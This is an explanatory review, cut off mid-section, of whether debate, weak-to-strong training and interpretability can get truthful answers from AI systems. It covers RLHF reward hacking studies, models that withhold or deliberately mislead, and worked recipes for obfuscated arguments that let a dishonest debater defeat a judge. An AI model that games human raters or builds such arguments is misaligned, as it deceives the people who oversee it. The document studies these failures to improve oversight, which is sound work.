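# Whether debate, weak-to-strong training and interpretability can get reliable truth out of AI systems

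## The problem of believing an AI's answer that you cannot check

People now ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check. For example, a man who takes medicine for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can safely add a common painkiller, and gets a confident answer. He has no medical training, would not know which online studies to trust, and cannot see his doctor until next week. He has to either act on the answer or ignore it. The answer is a hard-to-check claim for him, meaning that he lacks the expertise, access or time to establish whether it is true with reasonable effort or expense.

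AI safety researchers treat this as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2023) defined the aim narrowly as getting reliable, correct answers out of language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) on factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. In his view, a method may leave many questions open as long as the answers it does give are right, because a tentative list of candidate drugs for a new disease would be of little use. Getting a model to give the most accurate answer it can is usually called elicitation.

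### Three sources of wrong answers

The chatbot's paragraph about painkillers could be false for any of three reasons, and all three look the same on the screen.

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant information. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts that in February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first image of a planet outside our solar system. Anyone with a search engine could find that error, but a similar error about an unusual combination of medicines is much harder to catch.

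A model may have the right information and still give a wrong answer, because its training has favoured answers that human raters approve of. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that a language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media writing. Its answer may draw on any of these, depending on how the user asks and what training has rewarded.

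The third possibility is that the model has the right answer but withholds it because a truthful answer would interfere with some goal or instruction. Bowman and colleagues include models that intentionally mislead people among the cases that oversight must eventually handle. Information that a model represents or uses but does not state is called latent knowledge.

We can give a testable meaning to the loose claim that a neural network "knows" something. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples in the prompt or some further training on good data, makes it perform well. A model that fails a plain question but passes after such help already had most of what it needed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes honesty, which means reporting what the model believes,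 from truthfulness, which means that the report is true. A model that doesn't know the answer can therefore be honest and still wrong. Better elicitation won't supply the missing knowledge, and can at best get the model to say that it doesn't know.

### What training on human ratings rewards

The second source of error is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Developers first collect human ratings of the model's outputs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because having people rate every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the assistant over many rounds to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues describe the procedure as very effective when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

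Raters' approval rewards accuracy only to the extent that they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the assistant is right a share *p* of the time, and raters approve of right answers at rate *a* and wrong answers at rate *b*. Overall approval is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, or *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*). With careful raters, say *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, ten more points of accuracy raise approval by seven points. If raters approve of 60% of answers whether right or wrong, *a* − *b* is zero and extra accuracy doesn't raise approval at all. A more assured tone or a plausible citation raises *a* and *b* together, so approval rises by the same amount without any gain in accuracy. Learning to score well by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

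Researchers disagree about how far ordinary RLHF produces this in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems, then gave people three minutes to mark each story answer and ten to mark each program. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 points across three set-ups but barely changed correctness. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers, the *b* above, rose from 41% to 65% in one of the story set-ups and from 30% to 48% in programming. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

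Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward model for the story task was never given the story. The assistant was given a version cut so short that some 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough to settle the question. When they supplied the full text and moved to a newer model, with a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the programming result stands, though the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead but doubt that this experiment measured its size, and on the story task their case is strong. A grader without the story can reward little except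 plausibility, so the original result is a poor guide to training where graders can read the source, though it is less clear what it implies for questions where no grader can.

### What each family of methods asks of the human

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer to accept. The man with high blood pressure would read a case for taking the painkiller and a case against, and each side could attack the other's errors. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that approaches of this kind assume it is easier to recognise or criticise a correct answer than to produce one. The judge still has to follow the argument, and Bowman's talk raised the worry that human judges may have blind spots, kinds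 of argument that fool them however much they practise.

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on a large set of examples whose labels include some mistakes. The labels come from a person or, in most experiments, from a smaller model standing in for a person. The strong model might just copy the mistakes, but Burns and colleagues hope that it already has a good internal grasp of the task, so that the labels only need to bring out an ability rather than teach one. When the trained model ends up more accurate than its supervisor, the result is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The supervisor never has to understand the final answer, and so has to take it on trust.

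Interpretability researchers search a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. This does not require a person to judge the answer. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from those activations. In a simple version, they run labelled examples through the model, subtract the activations for one label from those for the other, and check where new text falls along the resulting direction. People usually have to supply the labelled examples and some reason to believe that the pattern still tracks truth on statements nobody can label. Of the three approaches, interpretability is the most direct way to look for knowledge a model withholds, because it does not depend on what the model outputs.

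Debate, weak-to-strong training and interpretability cannot extract a fact that the models involved do not have. The further claim that these methods would improve what the public knows needs its own evidence.

### Testing on questions that somebody can answer

To score a method, an experimenter needs the correct answers, called the ground truth, but the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Experimenters can get around this by choosing questions with known answers and withholding those answers from a judge who could not find them alone.

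Ajeya Cotra proposed the best-known version in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written, and the experts only grade the results at the end. Cotra asked, for example, whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or opening the medical literature, a case close to that of the man and his painkiller.

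Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, first while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant and then, on different questions, alone. They scored 57.2% alone, and the assistant scored 65.6% at best. Encouragingly, people using the assistant scored 75.4%, higher than either alone, though below the estimated 90% for experts. But participants' average confidence was 80% with the assistant, compared with 54% alone, which made them slightly overconfident instead of slightly underconfident. On the 84 questions where their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. The trial also had only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group of five, and participants learned the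 right answer after every question, which isn't possible with a real claim that is hard to check.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends the same design beyond quiz questions to software. Non-programmers guide a model that drafts the requirements for a program, and the paper measures success by how close their results come to those of expert supervision.

Debate experiments put the judge at different kinds of disadvantage, which affects how much we can conclude from a good result. With an information gap, the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a science-fiction story and showed the judges only the debaters' arguments and quotations, which a tool checked against the story. With a capability gap, judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters reason better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging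 strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tested both gaps, using reading tasks with the article hidden from the judge, and mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden. Debate improved on the judge's unaided answers in the reading tasks, but gave a small advantage or none on the other questions.

Information gaps are popular because they are easy to create. The experimenter withholds the article from the judge, and can supply it later to measure how well an informed judge would do. These gaps are also rather artificial. Bowman noted that in a long enough debate about a hidden story, the debaters end up quoting the whole story, so the judge can read it and ignore them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an early study with hidden stories, states that it covers only "a limited notion of expertise gap". The man asking about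 painkillers mostly faces a capability gap, because much of the relevant research is online but he cannot evaluate it. To reproduce that situation, Bowman's colleagues wrote graduate-level science questions that specialists in the right subfield could answer but other scientists mostly could not, even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

Recent work has moved towards this harder case. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had members of the public judge debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with no secret document on either side. A capability gap is harder to measure, though. Carro and colleagues rely on benchmark rankings to show that their debaters are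 more capable than their model judges, and they acknowledge that this is a limited measure.

### How much of the gap a method closes

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across experiments, because some questions are easier than others and some judges start out knowing more. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure that corrects for this, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

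If the baseline is 60%, the method reaches 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the method has gained 15 of the 20 available points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 75%. A PGR of zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative PGR means the method did worse than the baseline. Burns and colleagues define the baseline as the weak supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling as the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition.

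Other papers use other baselines, which can change the conclusion. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a student model with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and ends at 75%. If the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 75%, as above, when measured from the untrained student, and 50% when measured from the teacher. The table repeats this calculation with published accuracies from two papers, neither of which reports the PGR values shown.

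| Experiment | Baseline | Result | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | people alone, 57.2% | 75.4% | 90% | 55% |
| The same | best model alone, 65.6% | 75.4% | 90% | 40% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | judge alone, 60% | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| The same | consultancy, 78% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | judge alone, 48% | 76% | 92.5% | 63% |
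| The same | consultancy, 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 57% |

The 89% ceiling, which is the score for human readers of the story, comes from an earlier study. Khan and colleagues expect that readers would score higher on the questions selected for their own study. If the true ceiling were 100%, the 97% in the table would fall to 70%.

In consultancy, the baseline in two of those rows, a single AI argues for one answer to the judge. In the standard version, the experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues think this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) records further criticism of it as a benchmark. A paper can therefore truthfully report that debate beats consultancy even when judges do no better with debate than on their own. Carro and colleagues use a different baseline, what their human judges believed before reading the debate.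 Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% on two-way questions, where random guessing would score 50%.

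## How debate is supposed to favour the truth

Debate would be useless if a skilled liar did as well in it as an honest speaker. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the first detailed argument for expecting honesty to win, as part of a proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. The paper compares debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program has made a good move. But if two copies of the program play against each other from that move to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score.

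### The rules of the 2018 proposal

Two AI agents, conventionally named Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's equal loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's lie pass. Developers would train the agents by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. This keeps the two sides equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob could not refute. After training, users can take the stated answer without running the debate.

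Under the 2018 rules, neither debater has to lie, because both may give the same answer. The hope is that both will learn to give the true one. Many experiments instead assign the debaters opposing answers, so one of them has to defend a false one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at each turn, so the debate should end only when one agent has nothing left to say that would change it. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

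The full case for one destination would be a tree of points, counterpoints and replies far too large for anyone to read, so the debate follows a single branch, which Bob helps to choose. Assuming he can find the weakest part of Alice's case, he will attack there, so that branch can stand in for the rest. For the same reason, an agent who loses one point loses the whole debate, however good its other points were.

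The proposal rests on a central claim that Irving and colleagues offer as a hypothesis to test, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In an informal version, two people argued about whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal a single pixel. If the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but grass should leave more green just above or below that spot. Each new excuse gives the honest player another place where revealing the pixel could expose the lie. Players who knew the game found lying extremely difficult. If the claim holds generally, both agents should end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

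### What a limited judge could decide

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an argument from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with their size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough definition of what is feasible to compute. Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm *H* that reads a statement and outputs true or false.

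Working alone, the judge *H* can solve only problems in the class P, which are those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If one AI gives the judge a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can settle any question whose answer is yes exactly when some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true. These problems form the class NP. A very large sudoku is an example, because it is hard to solve but easy to check once filled in. When Alice has an opponent, Bob, she must find an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every reply *y* he can make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

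If the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

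Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If Alice claims 78,500, she must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. She then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

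The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always gets the small final question right. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as analogies and don't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude only that, in theory, the capacity of the trained models, rather than the ability of the person supervising them, could limit what debate achieves.

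The comparison with games also has a limit. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a paper on modelling this kind of debate, Kovařík and Carey observe that any two-player zero-sum game can count as a debate about who wins it or which strategy is best, but they admit that few problems come in that form. A debate about a medical question, unlike a game of Go, has no rules that determine who has won, so a judge has to decide and can be wrong.

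### From a large code change to one checkable fact

Much of the later theory concerns recursive debate, in which a debater supports a claim with smaller claims and the debate then moves to one of those. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for a pull request, a proposed set of changes to software. One AI writes the changes, which are too long for an expert to review carefully every time during training, and the other AI reviews them.

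The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in production. A person can quickly look up which version is running, and whoever is right wins the debate.

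The judge hasn't read most of the change and doesn't need to understand it, so the verdict's value as evidence about the rest of the code depends on how good the reviewer is at finding faults. If the reviewer would have found any serious fault, and its best complaint was a mistaken one about a library version, the code is probably good. If the change contains a fault that the reviewer can't find, the author wins anyway.

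### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano started with the 2018 rules and fixed one weakness after another. For example, some debaters used a vague term early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved when the original statement was made and doesn't know what has been argued since.

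They had no fix for one tactic. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can feasibly find it.

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which one. Bob knows the answer is wrong, perhaps because he has a separate proof, but he can contest only one subclaim and has to guess which. The judge catches the flaw 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees Bob dispute a correct subclaim. Arranging the subclaims in levels doesn't help Bob. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones, two levels lead to the same 100 endpoints, and a third level cuts his chance to one in 1,000.

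Such arguments are not hard to make. Barnes and Christiano's recipe is to pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong, then argue that the subclaim holds and that it implies your answer. In formal logic, to defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which requires knowing whether *A* is true. She can split each of the two again in a similar way. Seven rounds of splitting give 128 statements, exactly one of which is false.

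Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has a practical way to find them. Alice names some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that running the test is much easier than finding the factors. In the physics debates they saw no such difference that could alert the judge, and as far as they could tell they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. These are worked examples, and they don't measure how often obfuscated arguments would mislead judges.

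A judge can't simply reject every long argument with many necessary steps, because honest arguments can look the same. A dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest physics argument and already had around 30 subclaims. The widest disagreement at its endpoints was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

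The 2018 theorem avoided this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, enough to find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, debate can establish only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. They think this rules out a lot. For example, an expert with long experience may be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

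### Writing out the whole argument

To block obfuscation, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her complete reasoning in steps that a person could judge one at a time. Bob names a step he considers mistaken, and the judge looks only at that step. Alice would have to give a full derivation of the false subclaim among her 100, so Bob could find the error by reading through it.

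The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For reasoning that a person could check in *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

People often disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to judgements that vary between raters. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and asks the AI to combine the existing studies, leaving out any with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, Alice must predict the share of raters who would call it flawed, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her figure, actual raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call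 it flawed is close enough to her prediction.

The number of judgements can be constant and still be large. In this version it depends on *K*, a measure of how strongly the final answer reacts to small shifts in raters' opinions. With *K* = 1, the protocol as written takes 192 × 150² × log 100 samples, about 20 million, because it has to measure the raters' rate of agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point. This figure isn't a forecast for a practical version, since proofs of this kind are seldom written to get the smallest constant, and the paper's computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. But *K* still matters in practice, because the number of judgements grows with its square. When many small shifts in opinion can add up to a different answer, most of the saving disappears.

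The method requires the full transcript. In the code-review example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses an advantage of recursive debate, which let the debaters expand only the part in dispute. The protocol also can't help when a very capable system reaches an answer by a computation that has no transcript short enough for humans to check, as may happen for some answers.

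### Making the liar find the error

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2026 paper with the code-review example, is meant to keep arguments short and selective without rewarding obfuscation. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to attack any of them and only states how probable each one is. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She gains in proportion to the size of his error if she names its direction correctly, and loses if she gets the direction wrong.

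Until the last round, the protocol checks Bob's probabilities against each other, not against the truth. It compares the probability he gave a claim in one round with the probability implied by his answers about its parts in the next, and it rewards Alice for any inconsistency she predicts. In the last round, a human judges the remaining question.

In the example of 100 subclaims with one false, Bob knows only that one of them fails, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can profit only by picking the false subclaim, the one for which 99% is badly wrong, and she can't locate it either. She will almost certainly pick a true one, where Bob is off by one percentage point. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he is off by about a hundredth of a point. Bob also gives a probability for her original answer at the start, and she earns a small reward to the extent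 that he agrees with it, so she gets little of that reward either if she lies and he disbelieves her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this protocol. The first, completeness, gives an honest prover a minimum reward. If Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim, and her argument is stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. The second, soundness, limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any strategy Alice follows, there is a Bob, needing only moderately more computing power than she does, who can keep her expected reward to at most her rate of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error term. An Alice who is usually wrong therefore earns less than an honest one, so training on this reward should push her towards correct answers.

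An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from its true value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a dispute over whether most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. In the worst case, an error rate of 25% per study is therefore certain to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4.

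An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims is much more fragile. If, for illustration, the subclaims are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Real subclaims are seldom independent, and the result can be worse. If exactly one of the 100 is false and nobody knows which, each still has a 99% chance of being true, but the chance that all of them are true is zero. An error rate of 1% then certainly overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

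The same case helps explain a mistake in an earlier version of the paper. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance of each subclaim given how others have turned out, which made the main theorem wrong. The revision of July 2026 uses marginal probabilities, the chance of each subclaim taken by itself. With one hidden flaw among 100 subclaims, each has a marginal probability of 99%, but once the other 99 have turned out true, the last has a conditional probability of zero. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors of the paper, found the error and repaired it with the new definition.

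Only completeness requires stability. Bob can defeat any fragile argument by doubting each of its parts a little, so the protocol rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false. In code review, Alice would need to supply enough tests that the code still probably works even if Bob is unsure about any one of them. A long mathematical proof, in which one false lemma ruins the result, may have no stable version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to write such proofs in a form that software can check, and leave debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division is sensible, but it means the protocol protects judges from obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting honest ones that look like them.

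The gain could be large for stable arguments. With ρ = 4 and three levels, training needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to produce a useful signal. If Bob had to guess among ten subclaims at each level, he would catch the flaw about once in 1,000 debates. But the bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. Ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion, and 100 would be infeasible, so a long argument has to branch narrowly over many levels, which lowers the guaranteed reward. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Constructing him as the proof does requires checking the true answers at every stage, which nobody could do in practice, so developers would need another way to train him. The paper makes recommendations for experiments with language models but does not report any.

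### How little the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, and the earlier theorems didn't establish exactly how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single zeros or ones) that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict.

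Their basic protocol treats a computation as a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the location of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that location, which takes log₂ *s* bits for a circuit of *s* gates, and then reads the gate's two inputs and the output Alice claimed, which are one bit each. In total, the judge reads about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates and about 33 bits for a billion.

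The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can settle efficiently, a class slightly broader than PSPACE. For each of these problems, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This is close to the minimum, because if the answer depends on every bit of an input of length *n*, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. For an input of a million bits, that is about 20. Choosing at random what to read could reduce this by only about three bits.

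These figures again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list realistic debaters as an open problem. The theorem also limits only how many bits the judge has to check, not how hard each one is to check. Checking one logic gate takes no skill, but a statistician might need a day to answer "does this trial have a serious flaw?", which also has a one-bit answer.

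### What the judge has to get right

Across these results, the theorists have made the debaters more realistic much faster than they have made the judge more realistic.

| Protocol | Assumptions about the debaters | Assumptions about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Unlimited computing power and perfect play | Never errs on the final small question |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Can write out the full reasoning and predict how people would judge each step | Gives the right answer, or varies at random around a fixed rate of agreement |
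| Prover-estimator debate | Prover can answer her own subclaims and has a stable argument; training finds a good estimator | Gives the right answer in the last round |
| Debate query complexity | Unlimited computing power and perfect play | Reads a few bits and checks one step without error |

In the doubly-efficient and prover-estimator theorems, an answer counts as correct if very extensive human checking would accept it. So if all the raters share a misconception about, say, what makes a medical trial reliable, a debate that works as intended will lead to the answer that follows from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate could still work when the judge answers some questions wrongly, and the 2026 revision of the prover-estimator debate paper still lists systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

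Even rare errors could matter, because a liar can steer the debate towards questions that the judge gets wrong. The small experiment in the 2018 paper shows this. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels and used it as the judge. Two programs that could see the whole digit argued for different labels and took turns revealing pixels. Compared with showing the judge random pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

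The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule accuracy reached only 74.4% and 59.7%. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. In debate, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The likely reason was a rule that debaters could reveal only the pixels that made up the digit. This prevented an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

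Irving and colleagues expected people to have weak spots too, such as rating an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also wondered whether a judge can check that one statement follows from three others when all four contain unfamiliar words. And they worried about questions that require weighing many pieces of evidence together, since a debate follows one line of argument at a time. Their theorem suggests that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can do, but it doesn't show whether people reach that level. For the man with high blood pressure, a debate might depend on whether the leaflet in his packet of tablets names the painkiller, which he can check. But if it depends on whether five small trials outweigh a large one, he still has to trust whichever side sounds better.

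## Debates judged by people

Only experiments can show whether people judge well enough for debate to work, and the earliest results were discouraging. In 2022 Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, in which judges answered questions about long passages without full access to the text. Reading short arguments for the competing answers did not make the judges more accurate. A companion paper reached the same conclusion about two-turn debate.

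Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters were people who could read a story that the judge could not, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with language models, and their human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% unaided. Later experiments with human judges have found much smaller gains.

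When the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, debate has an advantage that has little to do with argument. Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around, and on one page he tells the first mate that the fuel is low. The honest debater quotes that line, and a tool confirms that the quotation is real. The dishonest debater can quote only lines that don't state his answer. The judge, who could not have found the right line among thousands, sees it beside a weaker one. Here the debaters help mainly by finding the relevant text. That would help a man with high blood pressure if one sentence in a leaflet answered his question, but it would help him less if he already had the text and could not tell what followed from it. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the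 judge already holds.

### What consultancy can and cannot show

In standard consultancy, the AI defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. If judges score higher with debate than with consultancy, the opposing debater has protected them from an adviser that misleads them half the time.

Real chatbots are usually right more often than that, and they argue for the answer they choose, an arrangement Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy. A judge who always accepts the AI's answer in open consultancy is exactly as accurate as the AI, and that accuracy can be hard to exceed.

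*Confirmation bias* includes a small test against this tougher baseline. The experimenters gave 192 people two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Half also read a case the model had written for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Participants who only chatted scored 69%, and those who also read the cases scored 73%. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by copying its answers. Longer debates might do better, but the experimenters knew of no public test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

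The same paper offers a less encouraging explanation for the exam trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an AI assistant outscored both the assistant and people working alone. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. For example, someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others would score 55% alone. If they instead copied an assistant that is right on 65% of those other questions, they would score 79% without evaluating any arguments. The transcripts fit this account. Conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter (an average of 4.5 human turns, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when participants didn't consult the assistant at all. The pattern did not appear in a second task about long stories, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand.

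Open consultancy is also a flawed baseline, because overall accuracy can hide how well debate exposes lies. If an AI answers 95% of questions correctly and deliberately misleads people on the other 5%, a judge who always trusts it scores 95%. A debate that exposed half of the lies but persuaded judges to reject a few true answers could score lower, even though oversight exists to catch those lies. Assigned consultancy gives lies and truths equal weight, so it can measure how well judges resist a lie, but it can't show that they would do better with debate than by trusting a mostly accurate AI. A convincing experiment would report both baselines and, separately, how judges did when the AI was wrong.

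### Judges who already hold a view

Irving and colleagues had worried that judges' prior beliefs might sway their decisions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The judges marked claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave a first answer, spent three rounds reading and questioning either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and could cite reference sources.

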